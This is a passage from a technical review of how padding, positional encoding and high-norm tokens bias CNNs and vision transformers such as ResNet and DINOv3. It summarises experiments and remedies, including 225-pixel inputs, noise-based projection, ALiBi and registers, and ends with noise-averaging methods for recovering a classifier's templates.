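Uneven padding also affects the weights during training. In the last reduction of a 224-pixel image, 7 of the 49 windows have zeros in their left column and none has padding on the right. For a 225-pixel image, 8 of the 64 windows have padding on the left and 8 have it on the right. In *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks*, Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the 3×3 patches that each layer of a ResNet-50 receives and compared them with the layer's average kernel. A few hundred images are enough to estimate the average patch well. At 224 pixels, the lopsided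 patches occurred almost only in the layers with a stride of 2 and the layers just before them, and the average kernels of the strided layers were lopsided in a similar way. After training at 225 pixels, both asymmetries disappeared. One kernel at 224 was lopsided even though its average patch was symmetric, so the patches do not fully explain the asymmetry in the kernels, but this kernel's asymmetry also disappeared at 225.

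### Accuracy at 224 and 225 pixels

Alsallakh and colleagues trained five ImageNet classifiers at two input sizes, 224 and 225 pixels. They enlarged the images from 224 to 225 without adding picture content by putting one line of constant pixels on a randomly chosen side.

| Network | 224×224 | 225×225 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.19% | 68.80% | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.93% | 70.27% | 0.34 |
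| ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 73.72% | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65% | 76.01% | 0.36 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 77.67% | 0.30 |

Each network and size has only one reported figure, with no repeated training runs, so it is unclear whether any single gain exceeds the normal variation between runs. It is more persuasive that all five comparisons show a gain, which would happen only once in 32 tries if the size made no difference and the comparisons were independent. But besides making the padding even, the change in size enlarges a ResNet's final map from 7×7 to 8×8, so the network averages over 64 positions instead of 49, which might help a little on its own.

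A study of rotation shows more clearly how much a one-pixel difference in image size can matter. In *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023) used networks that apply every kernel in four orientations, so that turning the image by 90° should leave the scores unchanged. They trained a tiny network of this kind to tell an image from its rotated copy, which ought to be impossible. The network did this perfectly with a 32-pixel image but could not do it at all with a 33-pixel image.

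The next experiment compared larger networks with even and uneven sampling, again by changing the input size. On CIFAR-10, with test images in all four orientations, the even version scored 93.4% and the uneven one 79.2%. On upright images only, the uneven version scored higher, 94.8% against 93.4%, because uneven sampling had allowed it to exploit the upright orientation of the training photographs. On ImageNet, the gap across all four orientations was slightly smaller, 72.6% against 60.0%, and upright accuracy was nearly equal (72.55% and 72.48%, from single runs).

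Ordinary ResNets do not have rotated copies of their kernels, so these gaps do not directly apply to them. Still, the results suggest that standard test accuracy is a poor measure of the harm from uneven padding, and that removing the unevenness can lower accuracy when direction is informative. On upright handwritten digits, Edixhoven and colleagues found an average accuracy over 100 training runs of 97.7% with even sampling and 98.4% to 98.5% without it.

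### Scoring the symmetry of averaged kernels

The mean kernel of a layer is the average of all its k×k kernels, over both input and output channels, and can be computed without any images. Pairs of mirrored kernels cancel each other's asymmetry in this average, just as they do in the mean feature map, so if the mean kernel is asymmetric, the layer as a whole has a directional bias.

In *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, Alsallakh and colleagues put a number on the lopsidedness. A square has eight symmetries: leaving it alone, three rotations, and reflections across the vertical axis, the horizontal axis and the two diagonals. Their score applies the seven that do something:

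S(K) = 1 − (1/14) Σ ‖T(K̂) − K̂‖

where K̂ is the mean kernel divided by its own length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), T runs over the seven transformations, and ‖·‖ is again the length. Two kernels of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so S lies between 0 and 1.

For a kernel with rows (1, 2, 1), (2, 4, 2) and (1, 2, 1), all seven transformations change nothing, and S = 1.

A kernel with ones in the left column and zeros elsewhere has length √3. Flipping it top to bottom changes nothing. Flipping it left to right, or rotating it by 180°, moves the ones to the right column, which gives a distance of √6/√3 = 1.414. The other two rotations and the two diagonal reflections turn the column into a row that shares one corner with it, which gives a distance of √4/√3 = 1.155. The distances sum to 2 × 1.414 + 4 × 1.155 = 7.447, so S = 1 − 7.447/14 = 0.47.

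A kernel can score low without having a left–right bias. One with ones in the middle column is identical to its left–right flip but scores only 0.67, because rotation turns the vertical stripe into a horizontal one. An auditor checking for left–right bias should look at the left–right term separately. It is 0 for the middle column and 1.414 for the left one. Dividing by the length also hides how strong the mean kernel is, so when the individual kernels nearly cancel, a low score may be mostly noise.

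Alsallakh and colleagues found high symmetry scores in most layers of VGG-16 and Inception-V3, two ImageNet classifiers, with a lower score in the first layer. VGG-16 did not show this symmetry before training. In ResNet-18, the scores dropped sharply, mainly at layers with a stride of 2. In ResNet-50, four changes restored the symmetry: training at 225 pixels, replacing zero padding with partial convolution, using a more balanced form of pooling, and smoothing the feature maps before downsampling them.

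To see whether this matters in use, they measured flip consistency in the segmentation network described earlier, whose labels became more stable under shifts after retraining with partial convolution, with almost no change in accuracy. Flip consistency is the share of pixels that get the same label whether one flips the image before labelling it or flips the labels afterwards. Retraining raised it from 91.42% to 93.61%, so inconsistent labels fell by about a quarter, a smaller improvement than for shifts. Training included random flips in both cases. The comparison does not prove that symmetric kernels were responsible, because partial convolution also changes what the network computes at the border.

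### Telling architecture from data

A lopsided kernel may also be a correct adaptation to the images, such as handwriting or photographs with the sky at the top, so an auditor needs ways to identify the cause.

The most direct test of where an asymmetry comes from is to change the input size or the padding and retrain on the same images. If the asymmetry disappears, it came from the architecture, as in the ResNets trained at 225 pixels. If it remains, it probably reflects the data or the task. When retraining takes too much compute, the location of the asymmetry can help identify its cause. An asymmetry caused by padding should appear at strided layers, and there is no obvious reason why image content would affect those layers in particular. The direction also helps, because uneven zero padding affects the top and left sides alike, gravity creates a difference only between top and bottom,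 and a preference for vertical strokes can produce a stripe that is symmetric from left to right.

Results from different datasets support this caution. Alsallakh and colleagues found that VGG-16's mean kernels were much less symmetric after training to count heads than after training to classify objects. Training on house numbers gave high symmetry in most layers, even though most digits look different when flipped, so a glance at the training images is not enough to predict what the kernels will look like.

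### Can a network tell that a photograph was flipped?

One can also measure left–right asymmetry in the data itself. An object is chiral if no rotation can make it match its mirror image, as with a hand or a screw. *Visual Chirality* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to collections of images, calling a collection visually chiral if flipping its images changes how likely they are. Hands are chiral, but a collection of hand photographs need not be visually chiral, because left and right hands are about equally common.

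To measure this, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 to decide whether a photograph had been flipped, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The training photographs came from Instagram and showed people. They also tested the networks on general photographs from Flickr.

| Training photographs | Preparation | Instagram test | Flickr test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Resized to 512×512 | 92% | 57% |
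| All | Random 512×512 crops | 80% | 59% |
| Without text | Random 512×512 crops | 74% | 55% |

Maps of the image regions behind each decision highlighted writing, watches (usually on the left wrist), shirt collars and phones held up to a mirror. On a collection of portraits, accuracy was 81%. Possible cues included hair partings, which ran from left to right about twice as often as the other way, and gaze, which was towards the left in more than two thirds of cases. The software that selected the portraits might have picked more faces turned one way, so the researchers tested the same network on another collection, where its accuracy was still 60%.

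The 92% is partly spurious because, with resized photographs, the network often relied on the corners, where image compression leaves traces. This fits the table, in which resizing gives the best result on Instagram but not on Flickr.

To isolate such traces, Lin and colleagues used images without any content. They generated random noise, for which a flipped image is exactly as likely as the original, and applied two standard processing steps. In demosaicing, a camera whose sensor records only one colour per pixel fills in the other two. JPEG compression then divides the image into blocks. A new network had to detect flips for each combination of processing and image width:

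| Processing | 99 pixels | 100 pixels | 112 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demosaicing | Chance | Near perfect | Near perfect |
| JPEG | Near perfect | Near perfect | Chance |
| Both | Near perfect | Near perfect | Near perfect |

The grids used in the processing explain the pattern. The colour filters on a sensor repeat every two pixels, so the filter grid is symmetric only if the image width is odd. JPEG blocks are up to 16 pixels wide, and if the image width is not a multiple of 16, the incomplete block is always on the right. No width is both odd and a multiple of 16, so the two steps together always leave a trace. Random cropping away from the borders hides the trace of either step alone, but when the researchers applied both steps and then cropped, the network still detected every flip.

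They predicted these results with a simple calculation that needs no network. For a processing step J and a flip T, compute

J(Tx) − T(Jx)

which is the difference between flipping before processing and flipping afterwards. If it is zero for every image, the processing cannot make a symmetric collection asymmetric.

An auditor should build a mirrored image after all resizing and compression, then check that the final array of pixel values equals its own flip. Flipping a stored JPEG photograph also reverses its compression traces, so a change in the network's scores may come from those traces rather than from anything visible in the picture.

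### How training produces mirror-symmetric responses

Networks that classify objects have to ignore most left–right differences, and several studies have examined how they come to do so. Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, measured flip equivariance in each layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, by correlating the response to a flipped image with the flipped response to the original. They left out the central column of each response map because flipping does not move it, so including it would inflate the correlation.

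Their design separates the effect of training from that of the test images. They ran 2,025 images of each type (rendered objects, photographs and noise) through both a trained and an untrained network. In the trained network, equivariance was higher for left–right flips than for top–bottom flips, and lowest for 90° rotations. In the untrained network, the gap between the two kinds of flip narrowed, so training had contributed to it. The gap between top–bottom flips and rotations remained, so it came mostly from the test images. With noise images, the untrained network showed no differences, but the trained network still showed slightly higher equivariance for left–right flips, which must come from the learned weights.

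The special status of left–right flips makes sense because gravity gives scenes a consistent up and down, so a photograph of a dog looks normal when flipped left to right but not when turned upside down. However, the correlation probably understates equivariance, because it compares each channel only with itself and so counts a pair of mirrored edge detectors as a failure.

Farzmahdi and colleagues then tested whether the images or the labels matter more. They trained the same small network twice on photographs of house numbers, with half of the images flipped. In one version, a flipped 7 still counted as a 7, while in the other it belonged to a new class. They showed both networks objects from nine angles, from left profile to right profile. Opposite profiles produced much more similar responses in the later layers of the network trained to treat a flipped digit as the same digit. The training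 images and the architecture were the same, so the difference must come from the task.

### Confounds in studies of networks and brains

In one face-selective area of the macaque brain, neurons respond alike to the left and right profiles of a face but differently to the front view. Farzmahdi and colleagues report the same pattern in trained networks and suggest that both have the same explanation. One could object that the pattern can arise from brightness alone.

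Suppose three units respond only to brightness, with sensitivities of 1, 2 and 3, and that a frontal photograph is twice as bright as either profile. The responses are (1, 2, 3) to each profile and (2, 4, 6) to the front. The three response patterns are perfectly correlated, so correlation shows no difference between the views. Many studies subtract each unit's average over the views before computing correlations. The responses then become (−0.33, −0.67, −1) for the profiles and (0.67, 1.33, 2) for the front. The two profiles are still perfectly correlated with each other, but their correlation with the front is now −1. This makes the units appear to be tuned to mirrored views, even though they respond only to brightness.

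Revsine, Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Model for Discordant and Concordant Results in Human Neuroimaging Studies*, found such imbalances of brightness and contrast in two popular collections of face photographs. They fed the photographs to an eight-layer network with random connections. The network had two halves, like the hemispheres of a brain, with more links between them in later layers. Those later layers appeared to have mirror-symmetric tuning if the analysis subtracted the averages, or if it measured plain distance instead of correlation. The symmetry was absent when the analysis used correlation without subtraction. The choice of analysis could explain why studies of the human brain had disagreed.

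The network study is open to the same objection. Farzmahdi and colleagues subtracted each unit's average response and then used correlation. They had equalised the objects' average brightness and contrast, but Ramirez, Katti and Bandettini (2025) report in the conference presentation *Understanding visual symmetry-related responses in brains and machines* that such confounds remain in those images. They argue that equalising whole images does not work because networks, like eyes, give more weight to the centre. They recommend deliberately varying properties such as brightness and contrast and testing which competing explanation best predicts new data.

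The house-number result is harder to dismiss. Both networks were tested on the same objects and analysed in the same way, so an imbalance in brightness alone could not produce the difference between them. The imbalance could still make both networks appear more symmetric, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either network's score.

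## Separating position from content in vision transformers

Vision transformers are given position information by design, so tokens that vary across a blank image do not by themselves show a fault. An auditor also needs to measure how strongly the tokens vary with position and whether that variation disturbs comparisons between patches. Much of the research concerns DINOv3 and its predecessor DINOv2, which many developers use as a ready-made source of features.

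### Removing the directions that noise reveals

Cuttano and colleagues studied the positional bias in DINOv3 while building INSID3, which takes a photograph with one object marked and outlines the same kind of object in a second photograph. They averaged the tokens in the marked region and computed the dot product of this average with each token in the second photograph. Patches showing the right object produced high values, but so did patches at the same location as the marked region, mostly where the second photograph showed plain background.

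Suppose, for example, that each token has three values, the first of which measures how far to the right the patch lies. A dog's ear on the left of the reference photograph has the token (−3, 2, 0). In the second photograph, an ear on the right has the token (3, 2, 0) and a bare wall on the left has (−3, 0, 1). The reference ear's dot product with the second ear is −9 + 4 = −5, and with the wall it is 9, so the wall looks like the better match. Without the first value, the products are 4 and 0, so the second ear is the better match.

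In a real network, position affects many channels at once, so deleting one channel is not enough. The method instead looks for directions, meaning weighted combinations of channels:

1. Feed the network a noise image whose pixel values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Arrange the resulting tokens in a matrix F_noise, with one row per patch and one column per channel.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition F_noise = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions, in order of how much of the tokens' total squared length lies along them.
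3. Keep the first s columns of V as a matrix B.
4. For a real photograph with tokens F, compute

F̃ = F(I − BBᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. The product FBBᵀ is the part of the tokens that lies along the chosen directions, and the formula subtracts it.

B probably includes more than position, because a single noise image also contains accidental differences and the method does not subtract the average token first. But the choice of image made little difference. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, INSID3's outlines overlapped the correct ones by an average of 54.5% without the correction and 57.6% with it. Using five or ten images with little content (black, white, gradients and noise) instead gave 57.7%.

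INSID3 uses the Large version of DINOv3, whose tokens have 1,024 values, and removes 500 directions. That is a lot, since a steady change from left to right and another from top to bottom would take up only two. The same number cannot apply to the Small version, whose tokens have 384 values, and the paper gives no other number. Cuttano and colleagues found that the benefit levels off and eventually reverses as s, the number of directions removed, grows.

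To test matching by itself, they used SPair-71k, a benchmark of photo pairs with corresponding points marked, such as the same ear on two dogs. For each point in one photo, they picked the most similar token in the other and counted the match as correct if it fell within a set distance of the true point. The table shows the percentage of correct matches before and after the correction.

| Model | Threshold 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
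|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 Small | 26.8 → 27.9 | 43.8 → 45.7 | 53.2 → 55.6 | 59.8 → 62.6 |
| DINOv3 Base | 29.2 → 32.3 | 45.0 → 50.0 | 54.0 → 59.9 | 59.8 → 66.4 |
| DINOv3 Large | 32.7 → 33.6 | 50.6 → 52.0 | 60.3 → 62.1 | 66.4 → 68.6 |
| DINOv2 | 34.4 → 34.7 | 50.5 → 50.8 | – | 66.8 → 67.1 |

The correction improved DINOv3 by 0.9 to 6.6 points. The Base model benefited most, and it is unclear why. Before the correction, it was hardly better than the Small model, and at the loosest threshold the two were level. Even after the correction, DINOv3 Base only roughly matched the older DINOv2.

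Removing the strongest directions from any set of features might improve matching, whether or not they encode position. The same procedure gained only 0.3 points on DINOv2, which is partial evidence against this explanation. In another test, Cuttano and colleagues compressed the tokens to their 32 main components. The corrected tokens matched 7.8 points better than the uncorrected ones, so the removed directions were evidently of little use for matching. The researchers acknowledge that this does not prove that the method removes all the positional bias.

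INSID3 uses the corrected tokens to compare photographs but the original tokens to group patches within one photograph, where position is useful because nearby patches often belong together. *Lens* (2026), a search system for satellite images, uses the same projection but estimates it from a constant image. Because the directions do not depend on any particular photograph, one correction works for a whole collection.

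### Reading coordinates from the tokens

Matching reveals a bias only if the bias causes errors. Pawlowsky and colleagues measured position more directly, using readouts that predicted a patch's coordinates. For each micrograph, texture or noise image, they fitted a readout on a random sample of about 2.5% of the patches and tested it on the rest. They repeated this six times per image and averaged the results for each kind of image.

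The score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a patch's true coordinate, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average coordinate. A perfect readout scores 1, and one that always guesses the centre of the image scores 0. A readout that does worse than this scores below 0. For example, take three patches at 0, 0.5 and 1, and suppose the readout predicts 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The squared errors add up to 0.75, whereas guessing 0.5 each time gives 0.5, so R² = 1 − 0.75/0.5 = −0.5.

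This design can easily produce negative scores. DINOv2 divides an image 700 pixels wide into 2,500 patches, but the design uses only about 62 of them to fit the readout, and each token of the Small model has 384 values. With more values than examples, a linear model can fit the sampled patches exactly through chance patterns and then predict the others badly. A negative score therefore does not mean that the network encodes position in reverse.

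| Model | How it learned | Positional encoding | Micrographs | Textures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Without labels | Rotary | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2 (Small) | Without labels | Learned | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | Learned | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| SAM | As MAE, then outlining objects | Learned | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| DeiT | Class labels | Learned | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
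| CLIP | Matching images to captions | Learned | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| EVA02 | Predicting CLIP's features | Rotary | 0.09 | −0.23 | −0.10 |

The small samples make the high scores more impressive, because position must be prominent in the tokens to be detectable from 62 patches. They also make the low scores weaker evidence that position is absent. CLIP's tokens may well contain position in a fainter form that a readout with more examples would detect.

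Two checks support the high scores. When Pawlowsky and colleagues replaced the coordinates with random numbers, the readouts failed for all three models they tested. They also fitted readouts on one micrograph and tested them on other images. For DINOv2, the score fell from 0.80 on the original micrograph to 0.59 on a different one and 0.49 on a texture photograph. Much of the code for position is therefore the same from image to image, which is why a correction estimated from noise can work on photographs.

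Some channels of DINOv2 are almost pure ramps, with values that rise from one side of the image to the other whatever the image shows. Pawlowsky and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of setting the four most positional channels to zero, and the score on micrographs fell only from 0.86 to 0.84.

After the position channels are deleted, a readout can still recover position from a combination of the remaining channels. Suppose channel A equals the position p, channel B equals c + 0.1p and channel C equals c, where c depends on the content. B and C both look like content channels, but after A is deleted, a readout can still compute 10(B − C) = p. Projection can remove such a combination without deleting either channel.

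A high readout score is a poor predictor of harm. DINOv2 scores 0.86 on micrographs, yet removing the noise directions barely changed its matching. A readout can amplify directions in which tokens have small values, whereas the similarity between two tokens depends mostly on directions in which they have large values. An auditor should therefore run both tests, and could repeat the readout after the projection to measure how much position information remains.

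### What makes DINOv3 so positional

DINOv3's high score is surprising because its rotary encoding (RoPE) is relative, so one might expect a patch's token not to contain the patch's absolute position.

Position information can enter through the edges of the image. Suppose a row has three identical patches plus the class token and, before the softmax normalises the weights, each patch gives a weight of 1 to itself, 0.5 to each neighbour and 1 to the class token. The class token's share is then 1/3 for the middle patch, which has two neighbours, but 1/2.5 = 40% for an end patch, which has one. The end patches therefore take in more of the class token and become different from the middle one.

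Pawlowsky and colleagues tested whether an encoding can express position by training a single attention layer to turn a fixed random input into a grid of coordinates. The layer succeeded with both learned and rotary encodings. They also examined DINOv2 and DINOv3 layer by layer. Individual channels become less positional in later layers of DINOv2, which adds its positional encoding once at the start, but more positional in later layers of DINOv3, which applies rotary encoding at every layer. Zhang, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRASOR*, saw the same increase in DINOv3 when they compared the central patch and an edge patch of 45 micrographs with all the other patches. For their automated microscope, they use tokens from the fifth of DINOv3's 12 layers, where the positional bias is weak.

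Cuttano and colleagues suspect the training objective instead. DINOv3's training includes Gram anchoring, which keeps similarities between an image's patches stable over a long training run. They suggest this makes features more consistent within an image but may also strengthen links between tokens and fixed locations, especially where there is little content. They add that the different positional encoding may contribute.

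The readout scores are evidence against either explanation on its own. EVA02 also uses rotary encoding but scores close to zero, so rotary encoding is not sufficient. MAE and DINOv2 score high without Gram anchoring, so a strong positional bias does not require it. Gram anchoring could still explain why DINOv3 scores higher than DINOv2. The growth through the layers doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because Gram anchoring acts on the network's final tokens and might also affect late layers most.

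Networks trained without labels keep more position information than those trained on labels or captions, which is the clearest pattern in the table. SAM is a partial exception, but it was first trained in much the same way as MAE, and outlining objects requires precise locations. Pawlowsky and colleagues say they cannot yet explain the pattern. Separating the two explanations for DINOv3 would require training otherwise identical networks with and without Gram anchoring, and with each encoding, then comparing their readout scores, which neither group did.

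### Replacing the positional encoding

Pawlowsky and colleagues repaired DINOv2 and DINOv3 by giving them a different encoding, called ALiBi (attention with linear biases). It leaves the tokens alone and lowers the attention between distant patches:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d − mD) V

where D contains the distance between every pair of patches and m sets the strength of the effect.

Ordinary distances would still reveal which patches are at the edges. In a row of five, the distances from an end patch to each patch in the row are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, while those from the middle patch are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. The researchers therefore treat opposite sides of the image as adjacent, which gives every patch in the row the same distances of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2. Identical tokens should then remain identical. The researchers also fix m at 1 throughout, because letting the network learn it brought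 some of the bias back.

An existing network can be repaired without training it from scratch. For DINOv2, the researchers set the old positional encoding to zero, added the new one, and trained the network on ordinary photographs to reproduce the original network's tokens. They blanked out the four most positional channels, but the rest of the target kept its bias. The repaired network learned the content but largely not the position, because its new encoding can't easily express position. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a fixed encoding that gives each location its own pattern of values, and the bias came back.

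On micrographs, the readout score fell from 0.86 to −0.06 for DINOv2 and from 0.97 to −0.31 for DINOv3. On textures, the repaired networks scored 0.26 and 0.17, possibly because some of these photographs contain real gradients in colour, contrast or depth.

A blank image produced clear bars in the repaired DINOv2, although the design should rule them out. The researchers suspected that tiny rounding errors were building up across the layers. The bars disappeared when they added a little random noise to the distances, whereas the original DINOv2's pattern held up better under a similar test. An auditor who sees structure in the tokens of a blank image should try adding noise before drawing conclusions, because a colour picture of the main components can make very small differences look large.

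The repair makes little difference on ordinary photographs. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained linear readouts to label every patch in the standard VOC 2012 photo collection. The average overlap with the correct regions was 0.762 for the original DINOv2 and 0.769 for the repaired one. Shifting the photographs so that whatever left one side re-entered at the other barely changed the original's score (0.760). Trained on many labelled photographs, the readout had apparently learned to ignore position.

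In microscopy, a specialist may label only a few strokes in a few images, and a classifier can then mistake the location of those strokes for a property of the material. A test of this problem used electron-microscope images of nickel alloys, with five for training and 17 for testing. With one stroke per class in each training image, the original DINOv2 achieved an average overlap of 0.29, and the repaired version achieved 0.57. With more strokes, the best results were 0.69 for the original and 0.75 for the repaired version.

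The repair has drawbacks. For a 1500×1500-pixel image, the table of distances raises memory use from 240 to 765 megabytes. When the researchers enlarged a photograph of a dog to 1246 pixels, the repaired network's tokens reflected local colour and texture more than the parts of the animal. Position can also be useful, for instance in images of layered materials or images from a fixed camera.

### High-norm tokens and registers

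Vision transformers can also have a few tokens with a much larger norm, or vector length, than the rest. These tokens often attract attention from the class token, so they appear as bright spots in attention maps, frequently on plain background. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that they make up about 2% of DINOv2's patch tokens. According to *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025), some of DINOv2's tokens have norms above 150, while all of the original DINO's are below 100.

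Darcet and colleagues described the bright spots in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2024). They proposed that large networks reuse patches with redundant content to store information about the whole image. They added a few empty tokens, called registers, to the input and trained the network from scratch. The registers took over the storage, and the bright spots disappeared.

In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026), Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated these experiments and extended them to more networks. For the largest DINOv2, they confirmed that high-norm tokens lose local information. A linear readout identified the exact location of 45.5% of ordinary tokens but only 7.6% of high-norm tokens. High-norm tokens were better for classifying the whole image, with 68.3% accuracy against 50.0% for ordinary tokens. The class token reached 81.6%.

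Other parts of the original account did not hold up as well. Darcet and colleagues had linked high-norm tokens to networks with more than 300 million parameters, but the replication also found them in smaller ones. OpenCLIP-B, a small open version of CLIP, had even higher norms than the larger OpenCLIP-H. High-norm tokens also did not always lose position information. In OpenCLIP-B, the readout located them slightly more often than ordinary tokens (8.2% against 6.8%), although its average error was larger.

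Baxevanakis and colleagues found prominent spots in the attention maps of DINOv2 Large where the norms looked normal, so an auditor should plot both attention and norms. The threshold for outliers also needs care, because the replication counts the top 2% of norms as outliers, which flags tokens in every network, whether or not it has real outliers. In DINOv2 Small, which has no visible outliers, images could be classified from the flagged tokens about as well as from the others (57.0% against 55.6%).

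Retraining a large network just to add registers takes a lot of compute. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) avoid this by tracing the high norms to the units that produce them. In OpenCLIP-B, the high norms appear after the sixth layer, where fewer than ten units are consistently very active at the affected patches. To find such units, the researchers run many images through the network, locate the tokens whose norm exceeds a threshold, and average each earlier unit's activation at those locations. They then edit the units with the highest averages.

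The edit takes each such unit's highest activation in the image, copies it to a chosen token, and sets the unit to zero everywhere else. The high norm then appears at the chosen token. If that token is an extra one added outside the image and initialized to zeros, it works as a register without any training. Switching the units off entirely lowered OpenCLIP-B's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%.

The table compares the two kinds of register in DINOv2 Large. Object discovery means finding the main object without labels, and the score is the percentage of correct locations on VOC 2007.

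| DINOv2 Large | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation overlap | Object discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 86.3% | 48.2% | 32.2% |
| Trained registers | 86.7% | 49.1% | 56.2% |
| Register added afterwards | 86.3% | 49.1% | 53.8% |

Object discovery depends heavily on clean maps, which probably explains why it improves so much while accuracy barely changes. But the benefit is not general, since OpenCLIP's object discovery rose only from 30.8% to 30.9%.

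Jiang and colleagues also used the edit to test whether a high norm destroys local information. CLIP can misclassify an object if someone writes the name of another object on it, and this happened for 50.5% of the test images. When they moved the high norms onto the patches with writing, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the writing (7.6%). This is stronger evidence than a readout because changing the tokens changed the network's answers.

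The two studies seem to conflict on DINOv2 Large. Jiang and colleagues identified high-norm tokens in the model, while Baxevanakis and colleagues saw attention spots without high-norm tokens, possibly because the studies examined different layers or used different thresholds. The editing experiments show which units produce the high norms, but not why training creates such units, and Baxevanakis and colleagues consider the cause an open question.

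### Are positional embeddings to blame?

In *Denoising Vision Transformers*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024) instead attributed the artefacts to positional embeddings, the learned form of positional encoding. They saw similar patterns in small networks without extreme norms. To support their explanation, they reported that an input of zeros produced much the same pattern in DINOv2 as a photograph did, and that a DINOv2 trained without positional embeddings had no such pattern. They also found that the pattern stayed in roughly the same place in a video while the scene changed.

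The zero-input experiment is the weakest of these. A blank image's tokens can differ only because of their positional embeddings, and that would also be true if the register account were correct. If training has produced units that turn a few patches into storage, those units can respond to plain background in a photograph, but in a blank image they can respond only to position. The experiment shows that positional embeddings determine where the pattern appears, but they may not be the reason a network has it.

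The network without positional embeddings is better evidence, because the patches of a photograph differ even without them. However, the comparison was made by eye, and removing the embeddings also changes what else the network learns, so storage units may not have formed. The video is the hardest observation to explain with the register account. If high-norm tokens tend to appear on plain background, they should move when the background does.

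Yang and colleagues used the same idea to clean the tokens. They write a network's output as

ViT(x) ≈ f(x) + g(E) + h(x, E)

where x is the image, E the positional embeddings, f the content, g the fixed pattern and h whatever depends on both. To separate the terms, they crop, resize and flip one image many times. Content moves with the picture, whereas the fixed pattern stays at the same place in the grid. They then train a small extra layer on 10,000 cleaned images, so that new images need only one pass.

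On VOC 2012, this raised DINOv2's segmentation overlap from 83.6% to 84.8%. Some of the benefit comes from combining many views and is unrelated to position. In a separate test of the cleaning step, the overlap was 65.4% for the original tokens, 67.8% after combining views, and 70.8% when the researchers also modelled the fixed pattern. The extra layer also doesn't remove position completely. Pawlowsky and colleagues found that it lowered DINOv2's readout score on micrographs only from 0.86 to 0.80, and that it reduced the left–right bias but made the up–down bias more prominent.

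The two accounts probably describe different artefacts. The DINOv2 in Pawlowsky and colleagues' readouts already had registers, so registers do not remove the positional bias. Yang and colleagues' method also improved a DINOv2 with registers, from 83.6% to 84.5%. Conversely, CLIP has high-norm tokens although its readout score is close to zero, and Jiang and colleagues could move such tokens to any location they chose without changing the positional embeddings. They did not examine whether positional embeddings help to create these tokens, so the two artefacts may still have some causes in common.

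An auditor can distinguish high-norm tokens from positional patterns by shifting the crop. Bright spots that move with the plain background are probably high-norm tokens, which adding a register may fix. If a pattern stays at the same place in the grid, the remedy to try is the noise projection or a new position encoding.

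## Recovering a classifier's templates by averaging images

An auditor can estimate a classifier's template, the pattern of pixels that leads it to answer "cat" or "3", by feeding it many noise images, grouping them by the network's answer and averaging each group. Blank and mirrored images can show that a network favours a location or a direction, but they don't reveal this pattern. By chance, some noise images are a little brighter or darker in the places that affect an answer. Averaging removes most of the other variation and leaves those places visible.

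### From human observers to networks

The method comes from research on human perception. As Roop, Parrell and Lammert (2023) recount in *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation*, Ahumada and Lovell first had listeners report whether they heard a tone in noise, and Ahumada later adapted the method to vision. Gosselin and Schyns then asked people to spot the letter S in images that contained only noise. The answers yielded a clear S for every participant, but each had to judge 20,000 images.

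Networks are much faster. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, ran a million small noise images through a large network in about two minutes. In the two-answer version of the method, each image is a mixture of noise and one of two objects. The classification image is

c = (n̄₁₂ + n̄₂₂) − (n̄₁₁ + n̄₂₁)

where n̄ₛᵣ is the average noise in the images that contained object s and received answer r. If the images contain only noise, this shortens to c = n̄₂ − n̄₁. For a classifier with many classes, n̄₂ is the average of the noise images that receive one particular answer, and n̄₁ is the average of all the others.

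Each pixel of the result measures how closely the brightness there is related to the answer. Let r be 1 when the network gives the answer in question and 0 otherwise, and let p be the share of noise images that receive it. For a pixel with value x,

Cov(x, r) = p(1 − p)(x̄₂ − x̄₁)

Suppose the classifier labels a fifth of the noise images "3", and a pixel averages 0.2 in those images and −0.05 in the rest. The covariance between the pixel and the label "3" is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.04. If the pixel's standard deviation is 1, dividing by it and by the label's standard deviation of 0.4 gives a correlation of 0.1.

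Neuroscientists use a close relative, spike-triggered averaging, to find what makes a single nerve cell fire. It weights each image by the response instead of sorting the images into groups:

a = Σ yᵢxᵢ / Σ yᵢ

where xᵢ is a noise image and yᵢ is the number of spikes, or electrical pulses, that followed it. For a unit in a network, yᵢ is the activation.

### When the average matches the template

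Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, w · x, then applies a non-linear step. Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, proves that the average is proportional to w if the noise is radially symmetric, meaning that any two images with the same vector length are equally likely. Gaussian noise with mean zero and the same variance in every pixel meets this condition.

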